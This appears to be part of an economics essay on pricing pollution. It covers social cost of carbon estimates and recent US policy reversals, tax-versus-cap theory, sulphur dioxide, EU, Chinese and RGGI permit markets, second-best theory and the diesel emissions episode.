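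Critics suspect that the method can produce whatever number its users want. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) objects that EPA roughly tripled the damage per tonne while projecting less than a third of the emissions in earlier government analysis. Fewer emissions should mean less warming, and each extra tonne usually does less harm in a cooler world. The discrepancy is a good reason to check what else changed, but it doesn't show a mistake, because EPA also updated its damage models and lowered its discount rates. Lowering the rate from 2.5% to 2% alone raises the figure by more than half.

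Surveys of the wider literature don't settle on one number either. In *Meta-emulation*, Tol (2025) collected 14,152 estimates from 446 papers. In dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, their average is about $109, the most common values are between $20 and $27, and about 1% imply that emissions do more good than harm. Raising ρ by one percentage point lowers the median by about $18 and the 95th percentile by about $90, so greater impatience reduces the highest estimates most. Tol also compared the papers' assumptions with separate research on them. Using the values of ρ from that research would raise the median by $6 to $25, depending on the study. Using the values of η from one study would lower it by about $14, but Tol still concludes that published estimates are too low overall.

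Moore, Drupp and colleagues reached a much higher average of $283, with a 5% to 95% range of $32 to $874, in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (2024). They asked experts which kinds of model and discount rate were appropriate, then used machine learning to predict what the literature would have found with those choices. Tol disagrees partly because he doubts that this technique works well outside the range of existing studies.

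### What US agencies have done since 2025

The official American figure has changed even more than the academic ones. According to Common Dreams' *Is the life of a poor person worth less*, the first Trump administration cut it from $51 to $7 by leaving out damage in other countries and giving less weight to future generations. Most of that difference comes from whose losses are counted. The Biden administration restored the $51 as an interim value in 2021, and the EPA then raised it to $190.

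The second Trump administration has gone further and largely stopped using a figure. It disbanded the group of agencies that had maintained the estimate. In May 2025, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office told agencies that they would need to put a money value on greenhouse gases in "few to none" of their decisions. His memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), argued that such figures are too uncertain and would mislead the public. He listed future economic growth, population, technology and the discount rate among the unknowns, along with whether human emissions are changing the climate. Where a statute requires agencies to consider emissions, they are generally to count only effects within the United States.

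In January 2026, EPA extended this approach to ordinary air pollution. In *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, Feldscher (2026) reported that the agency would stop calculating the monetary value of better health when it sets pollution limits. This is harder to justify on grounds of uncertainty, because most of the deaths happen in the United States and within years. The calculation therefore doesn't depend on how to discount harms in the year 2200 or how much weight to give people in other countries.

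EPA has since repealed the rules themselves. In February 2026 it withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. In September it repealed the standards for power plants, and the environmental group NRDC has sued over that decision. Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026), in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, report that EPA has also proposed to find that it has no authority to regulate these emissions. Zycher (2026), in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*, recounts that the administration announced in late October that it would rescind limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production. EPA had published its $190 estimate to support that rule.

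The vehicle repeal shows how leaving a harm unpriced can change a cost-benefit estimate. EPA estimated that the repeal would leave Americans up to $1 trillion better off over 25 years. An August 2026 part of Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated a loss of at least $700 billion. EPA had left out the damage from both greenhouse gases and local air pollution, arguing that the effect of one repeal on global temperature is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Resources for the Future replied that small effects from many policies add up. EPA also counted only the first two and a half years of a car's fuel savings, so pollution explains only part of the gap between the two estimates.

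For the power plant repeal, Resources for the Future estimates that the lost health benefits alone are worth more than twice what EPA says the repeal will save. The institute built one of EPA's damage models, so it has a stake in these methods. But even without counting climate damage, its health estimate would have to be more than double the true figure for the repeal to break even.

### The case against letting a regulator set the price

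Economists who distrust Pigouvian taxes object first that even a well-intentioned regulator lacks the knowledge to set the right tax. Knowledge Problem quotes an example from the economist Bruce Yandle, in which a paper mill pollutes a river and does $10,000 of damage to someone downstream, who could avoid it by moving away for $5,000. The real cost to society is then $5,000, but the regulator will find the $10,000 figure more easily and tax the mill on it, so "the river will be too clean," as Yandle puts it.

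If the mill can stop polluting for $7,000, it will do so to avoid a $10,000 tax. Society then wastes $2,000, because escaping the harm would have cost only $5,000.

Yandle is right about the principle, but the $5,000 has to cover everything the person loses by leaving, including friends and a familiar home. If two people live downstream, moving them costs $10,000, and cleaning up the river becomes cheaper. People can avoid a harm only if they know about it, so $10,000 is the correct figure until somebody tells them what is in the water.

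An estimate can also err in the other direction by assuming that victims avoid harm better than they do. For coastal damage, the models behind EPA's carbon figure assume that communities foresee sea-level rise perfectly and always choose the cheapest defence. Real communities have spent much less on protection than such models predict.

The second objection comes from public choice theory, which studies politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. In Econlib's *Why I am Skeptical of Market Failure Corrections*, the economist Jon Murphy asks what reason an official has to find the right tax, or to enact it once found. Murphy's example is the American tariff on Chinese electric cars. A government that wanted lower emissions should have welcomed cheap electric cars, but it put a tariff on them to please its voters. Murphy expects the same political pressure to distort a carbon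 tax.

The swings from $51 to $7 to $190 to no figure support Murphy's view that politics shapes the number. The earlier estimates had gone through public comment and a review by the National Academies, but a new president could still discard them by executive order.

But one of Murphy's readers replied that politics also shapes the decision to have no tax. Leaving a harm unpriced sets its price at zero, which is also an estimate, and usually a bad one. In 2008, a federal appeals court sent a fuel economy rule back to the government for ignoring carbon emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied widely but held that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero".

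In the straight-line example at the start, a tax does better than no tax as long as it is less than twice the true damage. A carbon tax of $60 a tonne would therefore beat no tax if the true damage were above $30. In Moore and colleagues' distribution, the chance of that is more than 95%, even though the distribution is too wide for anyone to name the right tax with confidence. This result ignores the cost of collection and the exemptions that lobbyists would win, so Murphy's objection still has force there. Another of Murphy's readers pointed out that governments rarely do nothing about a problem this prominent, and that without a tax they usually adopt mandates and subsidies, which lobbyists shape just as much.

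So the critics have a good case for modest taxes and for keeping the political choices visible. A regulator could publish a small table of prices, with a row for each view of whose losses count and a column for each discount rate. A new government could still choose a different price from the table, but it would have to say which one.

### Charging after the outcome is known

Andrei and Garlappi propose payments that price a firm's distance from the average once the outcome is known. They avoid part of this argument because the regulator doesn't have to forecast how bad things will be.

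In the simplest version of their model, the price is p = κ[v − s(Ω − μ)]. Ω is the observed outcome, such as an index of network security, and μ is the level expected without the policy. κ is how much one more unit of the activity changes the outcome, v is what a one-point improvement is normally worth to society, and s is how quickly that value falls as the outcome improves. With κ at 1, v at $3, s at $0.20 and μ at 50, the price is $5 if the index is 40 and $1 if it is 60, as in the earlier cybersecurity example.

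Suppose the charge on a pollutant will be $100 a tonne if the damage turns out to be severe and $20 if it turns out to be mild. One firm's scientists think there is an 80% chance of severe damage, so it expects a charge of $84 and makes every cut that costs less than that. Another firm thinks the chance is 20%, expects a charge of $36 and cuts less. The firms don't have to agree, and whichever is wrong loses money.

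With an ordinary tax, the regulator would have to pick one forecast for everyone. If it thought the odds were even, it would charge both firms $60 without using what either knew. Andrei and Garlappi show that setting the best uniform tax also requires knowing firms' average costs and benefits, which their scheme does not require. They argue that their scheme would also be easier to pass into law, because firms that don't yet know whether they will gain or lose should all prefer it to a uniform tax. Once firms do know, some may oppose it.

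This would work only if every firm is too small to affect the average. If there are only four firms, one that adds a unit raises the average by a quarter of a unit, so it pays for only three-quarters of what it adds. The outcome also has to occur while the firms still exist and can pay. Most of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide will come after many of today's companies have gone. A regulator could tie the price to this year's total emissions instead, but would still need to know the social cost of carbon.

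Andrei and Garlappi also apply the scheme to an AI arms race, in which firms invest in AI to take customers from one another. The price is negative, so firms that invest more than average pay those that invest less. But the model assumes that this investment is wasteful. Losing customers to a rival is only a pecuniary externality, so a regulator would first need evidence that the race does other damage.

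Somebody also still has to name the outcome. Naming a broad one, such as the national death rate, would not catch harms that nobody has identified. The regulator would need a value of κ for every activity, and nobody knows that value when the activity's harm is undiscovered.

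## Choosing and running a tax or a permit market

Once a regulator has put a figure on a harm, it can charge firms that much per unit or issue a fixed number of permits. In the earlier example, a tax of $30 and a cap of 50 permits led to the same output because the regulator knew what cutting back would cost. A real regulator has to guess that cost. If pollution is more expensive to cut than expected, firms that pay a tax will cut less than planned. Firms under a cap will still cut as much as planned, but cutting the last few tonnes may cost far more than the damage they would have done.

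### Which mistake costs more

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when each mistake is the worse one. On average, the advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

- c is the slope of the marginal cost of cutting pollution, meaning how much more each tonne costs to cut than the one before.
- b is the slope of the marginal benefit, meaning how much less each further tonne is worth cutting.
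- σ² is the variance of the cost shock, the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of marginal cost.

A positive result favours the tax, so a tax is better when costs climb faster than benefits fall.

Suppose a regulator expects the best cut to be 100 tonnes, where the last tonne costs $100 to cut and prevents $100 of damage. It can set a tax of $100 a tonne or a cap that forces a cut of 100 tonnes. Each further tonne costs $2 more to cut than the one before, so c is 2. Costs are equally likely to turn out $10 a tonne higher or lower than expected, so σ² is 100. The table shows what happens if they are higher.

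| | Damage per tonne nearly constant (b = 0.5) | Damage per tonne rises steeply (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut at the true cost | 96 tonnes | 98.3 tonnes |
| Cut under the tax | 95 tonnes | 95 tonnes |
| Cut under the cap | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Loss under the tax | $1.25 | $33.33 |
| Loss under the cap | $20 | $8.33 |
| Advantage of the tax | +$18.75 | −$25 |

If costs turn out lower, firms cut 105 tonnes under the tax and the losses are the same, so these losses are also the averages. When b is 0.5, every tonne does nearly the same damage, so the regulator can set the price at that damage and let firms choose the quantity. When b is 4, the damage per tonne rises quickly as pollution increases, so missing the target by 5 tonnes causes a large loss.

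Uncertainty about the damage doesn't appear in the formula. If each tonne does more harm than expected, firms don't respond under either system, so both miss the better outcome by the same amount. Uncertainty about damage does matter when errors about damage and cost are correlated. On hot, still days, people use more electricity, which makes cuts expensive, and the smog is worse. A tax lets power plants pollute more on those days. If the errors about damage were as large as the errors about cost, a correlation above 0.375 would make the cap better even in the first column.

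The formula seems to favour a tax for carbon dioxide. One year's emissions add little to what is already in the air, so the damage from one more tonne hardly depends on how much firms emit that year, and b is close to zero. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) found that the same rule holds for each government when several set their own policies.

But the formula compares a tax and a cap that both stay fixed for a while. Pizer and Prest's *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* shows that permits can do better than a tax if firms may save them for later and the government keeps revising the cap. Today's permit price then depends on what firms expect permits to be worth in future, and a government that wants the greatest net benefit can use those expectations to reach the best outcome in every period. This would be hard for a government to do, and the recent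 swings in the official American carbon figure were not the careful updating it requires.

### Thresholds and bans

Some harms rise sharply at a threshold, such as Weitzman's example of the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Near that threshold b is very large, so a cap is much safer than a tax. He compares this to a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft, where the organiser would request that number rather than announce a price for flights and wait to see how many came.

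The argument depends on knowing where the threshold is. Suppose the fish in a lake are worth $10,000 and all die if pollution passes some level. If that level is 100 tonnes, the regulator should cap pollution at 100 tonnes. But suppose biologists know only that it lies between 50 and 150 tonnes, with every value equally likely. Each extra tonne in that range then adds 1% to the chance of losing the fish, which is $100 of expected damage. The expected damage is the same for every tonne, so b is zero, and a tax of $100 does better than a cap. This calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $10,000 as a loss of $100, which is reasonable for one lake. If the loss would be enormous and permanent, people may well prefer a cap of 50 tonnes, which avoids the risk.

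A ban is a cap of zero, and it makes sense when almost none of the activity is worth the harm. In the earlier example, the first unit is worth about $80 more than it costs to make. If each unit did $70 of harm instead of $30, producers would make 10 units under the right tax, for a net gain to society of $50. If measuring output and collecting the tax cost more than $50, society would do better to ban the product, as long as the ban was cheap to enforce.

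Bans are often easier to enforce, too. Weitzman points out that nobody can record how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed a particular control technology. Similarly, a laboratory can test a tyre for 6PPD far more easily than anyone can meter what the tyre sheds into a creek. A ban also costs very little where a good substitute exists, as meloxicam did for diclofenac.

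Trading can still help on the way to a ban. The EPA let refiners trade during the phase-out of leaded petrol in the 1980s. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that lead disappeared from the market faster than expected, and that trading saved about $250 million a year compared with ordinary regulation.

### Price floors and ceilings

A regulator can also combine a tax and a cap. It issues a fixed number of permits but promises to sell more if the price reaches a ceiling and to hold some back if the price falls to a floor. The system works like a cap while the price is between these limits and like a tax at either one, because there the number of permits changes instead of the price.

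In the example with b at 0.5, higher costs would push the permit price to $110 under a plain cap. If the government sets a price ceiling by selling extra permits at $102, firms cut 96 tonnes, which is the best amount. A floor of $98 also produces the best amount when costs turn out lower. With b at 4, the ceiling should be about $107 and the floor about $93, so the gap between them should be wider when the quantity matters more. These limits produce exactly the best amount only because the example has two possible shocks, but floors and ceilings also help in more complicated cases.

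California's carbon permits sold at the price floor of $27.94 in February 2026 (Mulkern 2026, *Dismal California carbon auction sparks call for higher permit prices*). Without the floor, the price would presumably have been lower.

A price ceiling holds only if the government will sell as many permits as firms want at that price. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants in ten East Coast states, keeps only a limited reserve. In March 2025 buyers took all 8.1 million reserve permits, which were available above $17.03, and the price still reached $19.76, according to Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update Dec 2025* (2025). In May 2026 the organisation that runs the market announced that it was monitoring the price, and the price then fell to $37. According to Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update July 2026* (2026), traders then decided that the states had few ways to hold the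 price down and bid it up to about $45. The June auction cleared at $35, a record according to Aton's *A Goldilocks moment for RGGI?* (2026).

### Running a permit market

The best-documented permit market is the American one for sulphur dioxide, which Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain. Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants turns into acid in the air and falls on forests and lakes, sometimes hundreds of miles away. The programme involved most of the decisions that such a market requires.

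Setting a cap takes as much knowledge as setting a tax. Congress capped sulfur dioxide at 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980. Schmalensee and Stavins report that nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of different caps. Congress instead aimed for the point where it thought further cuts would become much more expensive, and it wanted a cut big enough to satisfy environmental groups and honour a campaign pledge by President George H. W. Bush. When a cap is too loose, the permit price falls towards zero. But the price also falls when firms discover a cheap way to cut emissions, so the regulator has to find out whether they changed their methods or merely produced less in a recession.

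The government can auction permits or give them away. Congress gave nearly all of them to the power plants, which helped the bill pass. In theory, this doesn't affect who cuts pollution, because a plant that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it. The law didn't affect the size of the rancher's herd for the same reason. But the plant will also try to charge its customers for that lost sale, even though the permit was free. If giving permits away goes wrong, profits jump when the market opens. Congress expected to avoid this because state regulators still set electricity prices based on costs.

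Measurement problems are harder to spot, because firms that under-report their emissions need fewer permits, so the price falls and the programme seems to be cutting emissions at low cost. American power plants had to install continuous emissions monitors. Where that isn't possible, a regulator can compare firms' reports with their fuel purchases and with air measurements. Credits for cuts made outside the cap are especially risky, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the credits, and some have rewarded firms for creating extra pollution.

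The penalty has to be well above the permit price. Plants had to pay $2,000 for each ton they emitted without a permit, and nearly all complied. When permits briefly cost more than $1,200 in 2005, a plant could have expected to save money by cheating if its chance of getting caught was below 60%, but the monitors made detection almost certain. If many firms pay the fine instead of buying permits, the fine works as a tax.

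Most markets let firms bank permits, meaning save them for later years. Banking encouraged power plants to cut emissions early, while cuts were cheap. It also lets emissions in a given year exceed that year's permits. *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) studied 761 generating units that emitted about 7 million tons in 2002 with permits for only 5 million. The units' owners covered two-thirds of the difference with permits bought from other plants and the rest with saved permits. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* suggests allowing banking for pollutants that build up over time, because the year of their release matters little. If a pollutant does its damage immediately, firms could use all their saved permits at once and cause severe harm in a single year. Another risk is that firms save so many permits that the cap no longer restricts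 anyone.

Trading can also move pollution towards people. Schmalensee and Stavins found no serious local concentrations of sulphur dioxide, but Chan and colleagues found a broader shift, with permit sellers more often in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi and buyers in the Midwest and East. In 2002 this made health damage $2.1 billion, or 1.8%, higher than if every plant had used only its own permits, including those it had saved. The usual remedy is to set exchange rates for permits. If a ton does $15,000 of harm in the East and $5,000 in the West, an eastern plant should have to buy three western permits for each extra ton. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* warns that fixed limits for each source can still work better than trading when pollution in one place is a poor substitute for pollution in another.

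Finally, production can move to countries that don't charge for the pollution. Economists call this leakage, and it shows up as falling emissions at home and rising imports of the same goods. Leakage is a serious problem for steel and cement, but it mattered little for American power plants because electricity is hard to ship across an ocean.

### What the sulphur market achieved

Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. They met the cap in 2007, and their emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons by 2010.

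The programme cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, well below the forecasts, partly because rail freight had become cheaper. The United States had deregulated rail freight by 1980, and the price of hauling low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emissions cuts to this. The market also helped, by leaving plants free to use the cheaper coal. In the first phase, 59% of the cuts came from plants that mainly switched to or mixed in cleaner coal, and only 28% from scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust. If the law had required every plant to install scrubbers, plants might have missed the cheaper option.

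Forecasts of the savings from trading were too optimistic. Two studies published in 2000 had predicted savings of $784 million and $1.92 billion a year once the programme was fully running, compared with holding every plant to the same emission rate. Chan and colleagues used plants' actual behaviour in 2002 to estimate savings of about $200 million. They consider this a lower bound, partly because plants were still using up saved permits, so the cap was not yet as tight as it would become.

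The benefits were a bigger surprise. When Congress passed the law, some studies expected its benefits to about equal its costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, with more than 95% coming from better health, mostly fewer deaths. Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe deep into their lungs, and evidence that these particles kill grew quickly in the decade after 1990. The forests and lakes the law was meant to save have recovered much more slowly than expected. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that the government did "the right thing for the wrong reason". The health figures depend on uncertain estimates of risk and on the value placed on a life, but even a tenth of the lowest benefit estimate would be almost three times the highest cost estimate.

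The new evidence justified a much tighter cap, but the 1990 law gave the EPA no power to set one. President George W. Bush proposed a bill to tighten the cap, but it died in committee in March 2005. Two months later the EPA tried to do the same by regulation, requiring plants in many eastern states to hand in three permits for each ton. Traders had expected this, and the price at the EPA's annual auction rose from $273 in 2004 to $703 in 2005. The open-market price passed $1,200 later that year, partly because of hurricanes and broken railway lines.

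North Carolina and others sued. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent emissions that spoil a neighbouring state's air, and a market that allows unlimited trading between states can't guarantee that. On 11 July 2008 a federal court threw out the regulation, and the permit price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The EPA's replacement relied on separate limits for each state, which left little use for the old permits. They sold for $0.56 in 2012 and $0.11 in 2015, according to EPA's *2015 SO2 Allowance Auction*. In 2025 a single bidder bought all 125,000 permits offered for immediate use, according to EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction*.

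Emissions kept falling after the market collapsed because other rules were limiting them. But *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026) reports that sulphur dioxide from coal-fired plants rose by 18% in 2025, from about 597,000 to 705,000 tons. The 2025 total was less than a tenth of the 1990 law's cap, so the permit market did nothing to discourage the increase.

### The European carbon market

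The European Union opened its Emissions Trading System in 2005. The system covers about 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions, including those from power plants, heavy industry, ships and many flights. Dwyer (2026) reports in *Q&A*, a Carbon Brief explainer, that firms now buy about 57% of the permits at auction and receive the rest free. The auctions raised around €43 billion in 2025.

For years the price was too low to matter much. After the 2008 financial crisis, factories produced less and needed fewer permits, but the EU kept issuing them on the old schedule, so unused permits piled up. In 2017 a permit for one tonne still cost about €8.

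The EU responded with a "market stability reserve", which began operating in 2019. When too many unused permits are in circulation, the EU withholds some from its auctions, and when permits run short, it releases them. At the current rate of 24%, a surplus of 1.5 billion permits would lead the EU to withhold 360 million in a year. Unlike a price floor, the reserve doesn't guarantee a minimum price, because it depends only on the number of unused permits. But the price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80, probably partly because of the reserve and plans for a tighter cap.

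Emissions in the sectors the market covers have fallen by more than half since 2005, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). Recessions and subsidies for wind and solar power also reduced emissions, so that figure overstates the market's effect. Dwyer cites a London School of Economics analysis that found the market contributed to a 41% reduction in industrial emissions over 2021–23, or about 800 million tonnes a year. If that is roughly right, the market had a large effect once the price was high.

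The high price also drew political opposition. In March 2026, ten governments, including those of Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the system an "existential risk" to important industries, and Italy had already asked the EU to suspend it. In July the Commission proposed to loosen it. Under current law, the cap falls each year by 4.3% of a fixed baseline (4.4% from 2028) and would reach zero around 2039. The Commission wants the cap to fall by 3.7% a year from 2031 and by only 1.7% from 2036. Its proposal would also extend the period in which free permits are given out and halve the rate at which the reserve absorbs surplus permits. The campaign group WWF estimates that the changes would allow an extra 2 billion tonnes of emissions, and EEB's *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* warns of another chronic surplus.

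Permit prices rose by only about 2% after the announcement and then settled at around €79, according to S&P Global. The reaction was probably small because traders had expected something similar.

The argument continued through the autumn. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) described a leaked compromise meant to shield industry from rising costs. A week later, eight governments united to defend the market, as Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026) reported. In December the European Parliament's environment committee backed a slightly tighter cap with more free permits, according to EUbusiness' *MEPs want compromise on EU plan for carbon market after 2030* (2026). The committee's version would lower the cap by about 30% of the baseline over the ten years to 2040, compared with 27% under the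 Commission's. The committee also asked the Commission to consider by 2030 whether the system should include data centres. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final law.

A separate European market for heating and transport fuels will open in 2028 with a soft price ceiling. If the price passes €45, the EU will release 40 million extra permits. A limited reserve like this may run out, as the American states found.

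### China's market and the border charge

China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021, is the world's largest by emissions covered. Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026) reports that it includes 3,680 large emitters in power, steel, cement and aluminium, which release about 8.3 billion tonnes a year, more than 65% of the country's carbon dioxide. The government plans to add petrochemicals and other industries, which would raise the share to about 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's national carbon emissions market sees trading volume top 930 mln tonnes* (2026).

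Unlike in the European market, China mostly hands out permits according to how much a firm produces. A steelworks that doubles its output receives roughly twice as many permits. It gains by making each tonne of steel more cleanly but has little reason to make less steel, so total emissions can rise while every firm complies. The government plans to limit total emissions and sell some permits by 2030. The average price in the first eight months of 2026 was 83.86 yuan a tonne, or about $12, according to *行业扩围提速 全国碳市场迎发展新阶段* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 经济参考报. Firms traded permits for only 235 million tonnes in 2025, around 3% of the emissions covered, and much of the trading happens just before the yearly deadline.

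The gap between European and Chinese permit prices makes leakage a worry. Suppose making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €80 a permit, a European steelmaker pays €160 per tonne of steel that a foreign rival may not have to pay. The EU first responded by giving out free permits. A steelmaker that receives two free permits per tonne of steel has no extra cost, and it still earns €80 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids. But the price of steel then leaves out the €160, so carmakers and builders have no reason to use less steel.

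The newer answer is a charge on imports, called the "carbon border adjustment mechanism", which the EU began to phase in at the start of 2026. Importers of certain goods pay according to the carbon dioxide released in making them. European and foreign steel then both carry the €160, and the EU can withdraw the free permits. The Commission now wants to take until 2038 to do so. The charge doesn't help European firms that sell abroad, where their rivals still pay less. Parliament's committee wants to protect those exports with relief worth up to 114 million permits.

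The charge raises the measurement problem again, because European officials can't easily monitor a steelworks in China and use a default figure when they lack good data. 刘 (2026), in *中国碳市场体系发展报告*, a report on China's carbon markets, complains that the defaults for Chinese goods are too high and that exporters pay twice because the EU does not yet recognise what they have already paid for carbon at home. Refusing to deduct a carbon price that a firm has already paid is hard to defend. A high default is more reasonable, as long as cleaner factories can avoid it by having their emissions checked, because it gives firms a reason to disclose their emissions data.

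### What permit prices measure

In 2026 the right to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide cost about $12 in China, $28 in California, $35 in the northeastern US states and €79 in Europe. A tonne does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted, but the prices differ because some governments set tighter limits and because emissions cuts cost more in some places. All these prices are far below the EPA's 2023 estimate of $190 in damage per tonne.

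The gap was much wider for sulphur dioxide. The figures from Chan and colleagues imply total health damage of about $117 billion in 2002, or roughly $11,000 for each ton power plants emitted. Permits sold for $273 at the 2004 auction. A trader who knew how harmful fine particles were would have had no reason to bid more, because a permit is worth only what it saves its holder in clean-up costs. The medical research raised the price when traders began to expect the government to act on it, and the price fell again when the court blocked the government from acting.

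The market led power companies to cheap ways of cutting sulphur dioxide, including some that no regulator had planned, such as burning coal from Wyoming. But ecologists and doctors had to find out what the gas was doing, and Congress had to decide how much to allow. It would have helped if the 1990 law had set dates for reviewing the cap and let the EPA change it when the science changed. Power companies would have had less certainty when they invested, but the fixed cap gave them little in the end either. Reviewers could also check whether the list of covered substances was still right, because a plant in any of these markets needs no permit for an unlisted pollutant.

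## When only some harms carry a price

Charging for a listed pollutant can also make an unlisted one worse. Suppose a factory can make its product in two ways. All figures are in dollars per unit.

| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | 50 | 55 |
| Priced harm | 10 | 2 |
| Unpriced harm | 0 | 15 |
| What the firm pays without a tax | 50 | 55 |
| What the firm pays with a tax | 60 | 57 |
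| Full cost to society | 60 | 72 |

Without a tax, the firm uses A. A tax exactly equal to the priced harm makes B cheaper for the firm, so it switches, and the cost to society rises from $60 to $72. The firm spends an extra $5 to avoid $8 of priced harm, but adds $15 of unpriced harm. Official statistics will still show the priced harm falling by 80%.

The tax could backfire even if B were less dirty. The switch is worth only $3 to society after the extra production cost, so any unpriced harm above $3 makes it a mistake. A tax at half the true damage would have worked better here, because the firm would have paid $55 with A and $56 with B, and so stayed with A.

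### The theory of the second best

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general version of this result in 1956. An economy has to meet many conditions at once to be fully efficient, and if it can't meet one of them, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, compares this to baking a chocolate cake without chocolate. Following the rest of the recipe is a bad idea, and it would be better to bake something else or go to a bakery.

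Lancaster's illustration had three industries. One was competitive, one was a monopoly that nobody could change, and the third was a monopoly whose price the government controlled. In a fully efficient economy, the third industry would charge what its last unit cost to make. But the second industry already charged too much and sold too little, and a low price in the third could draw away more of its customers, so the best price for the third industry was generally above the cost of its last unit.

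The same reasoning gives a formula for a tax when a substitute does unpriced harm. If D is the damage from one unit of the taxed product, E is the unpriced damage from one unit of the substitute, and φ is the number of extra units of the substitute that people use for each unit of the product they give up, then

best tax = D − φE

In the straight-line example from the start, each unit did $30 of harm (D). Suppose people replace each unit they give up with 0.8 units of a substitute that does $25 of unpriced harm per unit. Each unit given up then adds $20 of harm elsewhere, so the best tax is $30 − $20 = $10.

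| Tax | Output | Gain to buyers and producers, before tax | Harm from the product | Added harm from the substitute | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 0 | 800 |
| $10 | 70 | 3,150 | 2,100 | 200 | 850 |
| $30 | 50 | 2,750 | 1,500 | 600 | 650 |

The $30 tax, which was ideal without a dirty substitute, is now worse than no tax. With linear supply and demand and constant damage per unit, this happens whenever φE is more than half of D. The units that a full tax removes were worth an average of $15 each to buyers and producers. Removing one avoids $30 of harm, so society gains only $15 on average, and $15 of displaced harm cancels that gain.

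Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, complains that critics read the theorem as advice to do nothing until someone has solved for the whole economy. He and Lancaster meant only to warn against applying the textbook rule to one market at a time. He thinks governments should tax heavy polluters, and says he would never have given policy advice if he had believed what the critics attribute to him.

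### Paying for the part of a job that someone can measure

Employers have a similar problem when they can measure only some of what they want from a worker. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't cover. One teacher in South Carolina even gave pupils the test answers.

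In the simplest version of their model, the worker cares only about total effort, so the worker spends every hour on whichever task pays more. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary works 40 hours, split evenly between test preparation and encouraging curiosity, as the school asks. A bonus for test preparation alone raises the total to 50 hours, all spent on test preparation. If pupils need both kinds of teaching, they are worse off even though the teacher is working harder.

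Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for the worker's time. A flat wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure some of the work well. They think this explains why a freelance writer may earn a fee per word while a staff reporter at the same publication gets a salary.

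They present their results as variations on the theory of the second best. The case for weak incentives is less convincing for pollution than for teaching. The flat wage works because most people will do a fair amount of their job without a bonus, but a factory that pays nothing for its smoke has no similar tendency to reduce it. For a regulator, the more useful lesson is that a restriction can partly replace an incentive. An employer who can't measure a salesperson's performance well can forbid them to sell other companies' products. Similarly, a regulator who can't measure B's unpriced harm may be able to stop firms from using B.

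Splitting up the tasks can also help. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other those that are hard to measure, and offer strong incentives only to the first worker. A city could similarly pay a contractor per tonne of waste collected but pay inspectors a salary to check where the waste goes.

### Diesel cars, waste gas and ship fuel

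In 2001, Britain tied its annual tax on new cars to their carbon dioxide emissions, and in 2002 it did the same for company car tax. Diesel engines use less fuel per kilometre than petrol engines, so these taxes favoured diesel cars. Their share of new British cars rose from about 14% in 2000 to about half in 2012. In western Europe as a whole, the share peaked at about 55% in 2011, though most countries there had also taxed diesel fuel less than petrol since long before climate change was a concern.

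Diesels also emit more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form fine particles. Britain responded by adding three percentage points to the tax rate for diesel company cars, and European rules limited emissions per kilometre. But the standard introduced in 2009 let a diesel emit three times as much as a petrol car, and officials tested compliance in a laboratory. On the road, many diesels emitted several times their limit. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars had software that could recognise an official test and reduce emissions during it. Susan Anenberg and colleagues later estimated that emissions above the legal limits from diesel vehicles, including trucks and buses, caused about 38,000 early deaths worldwide that year.

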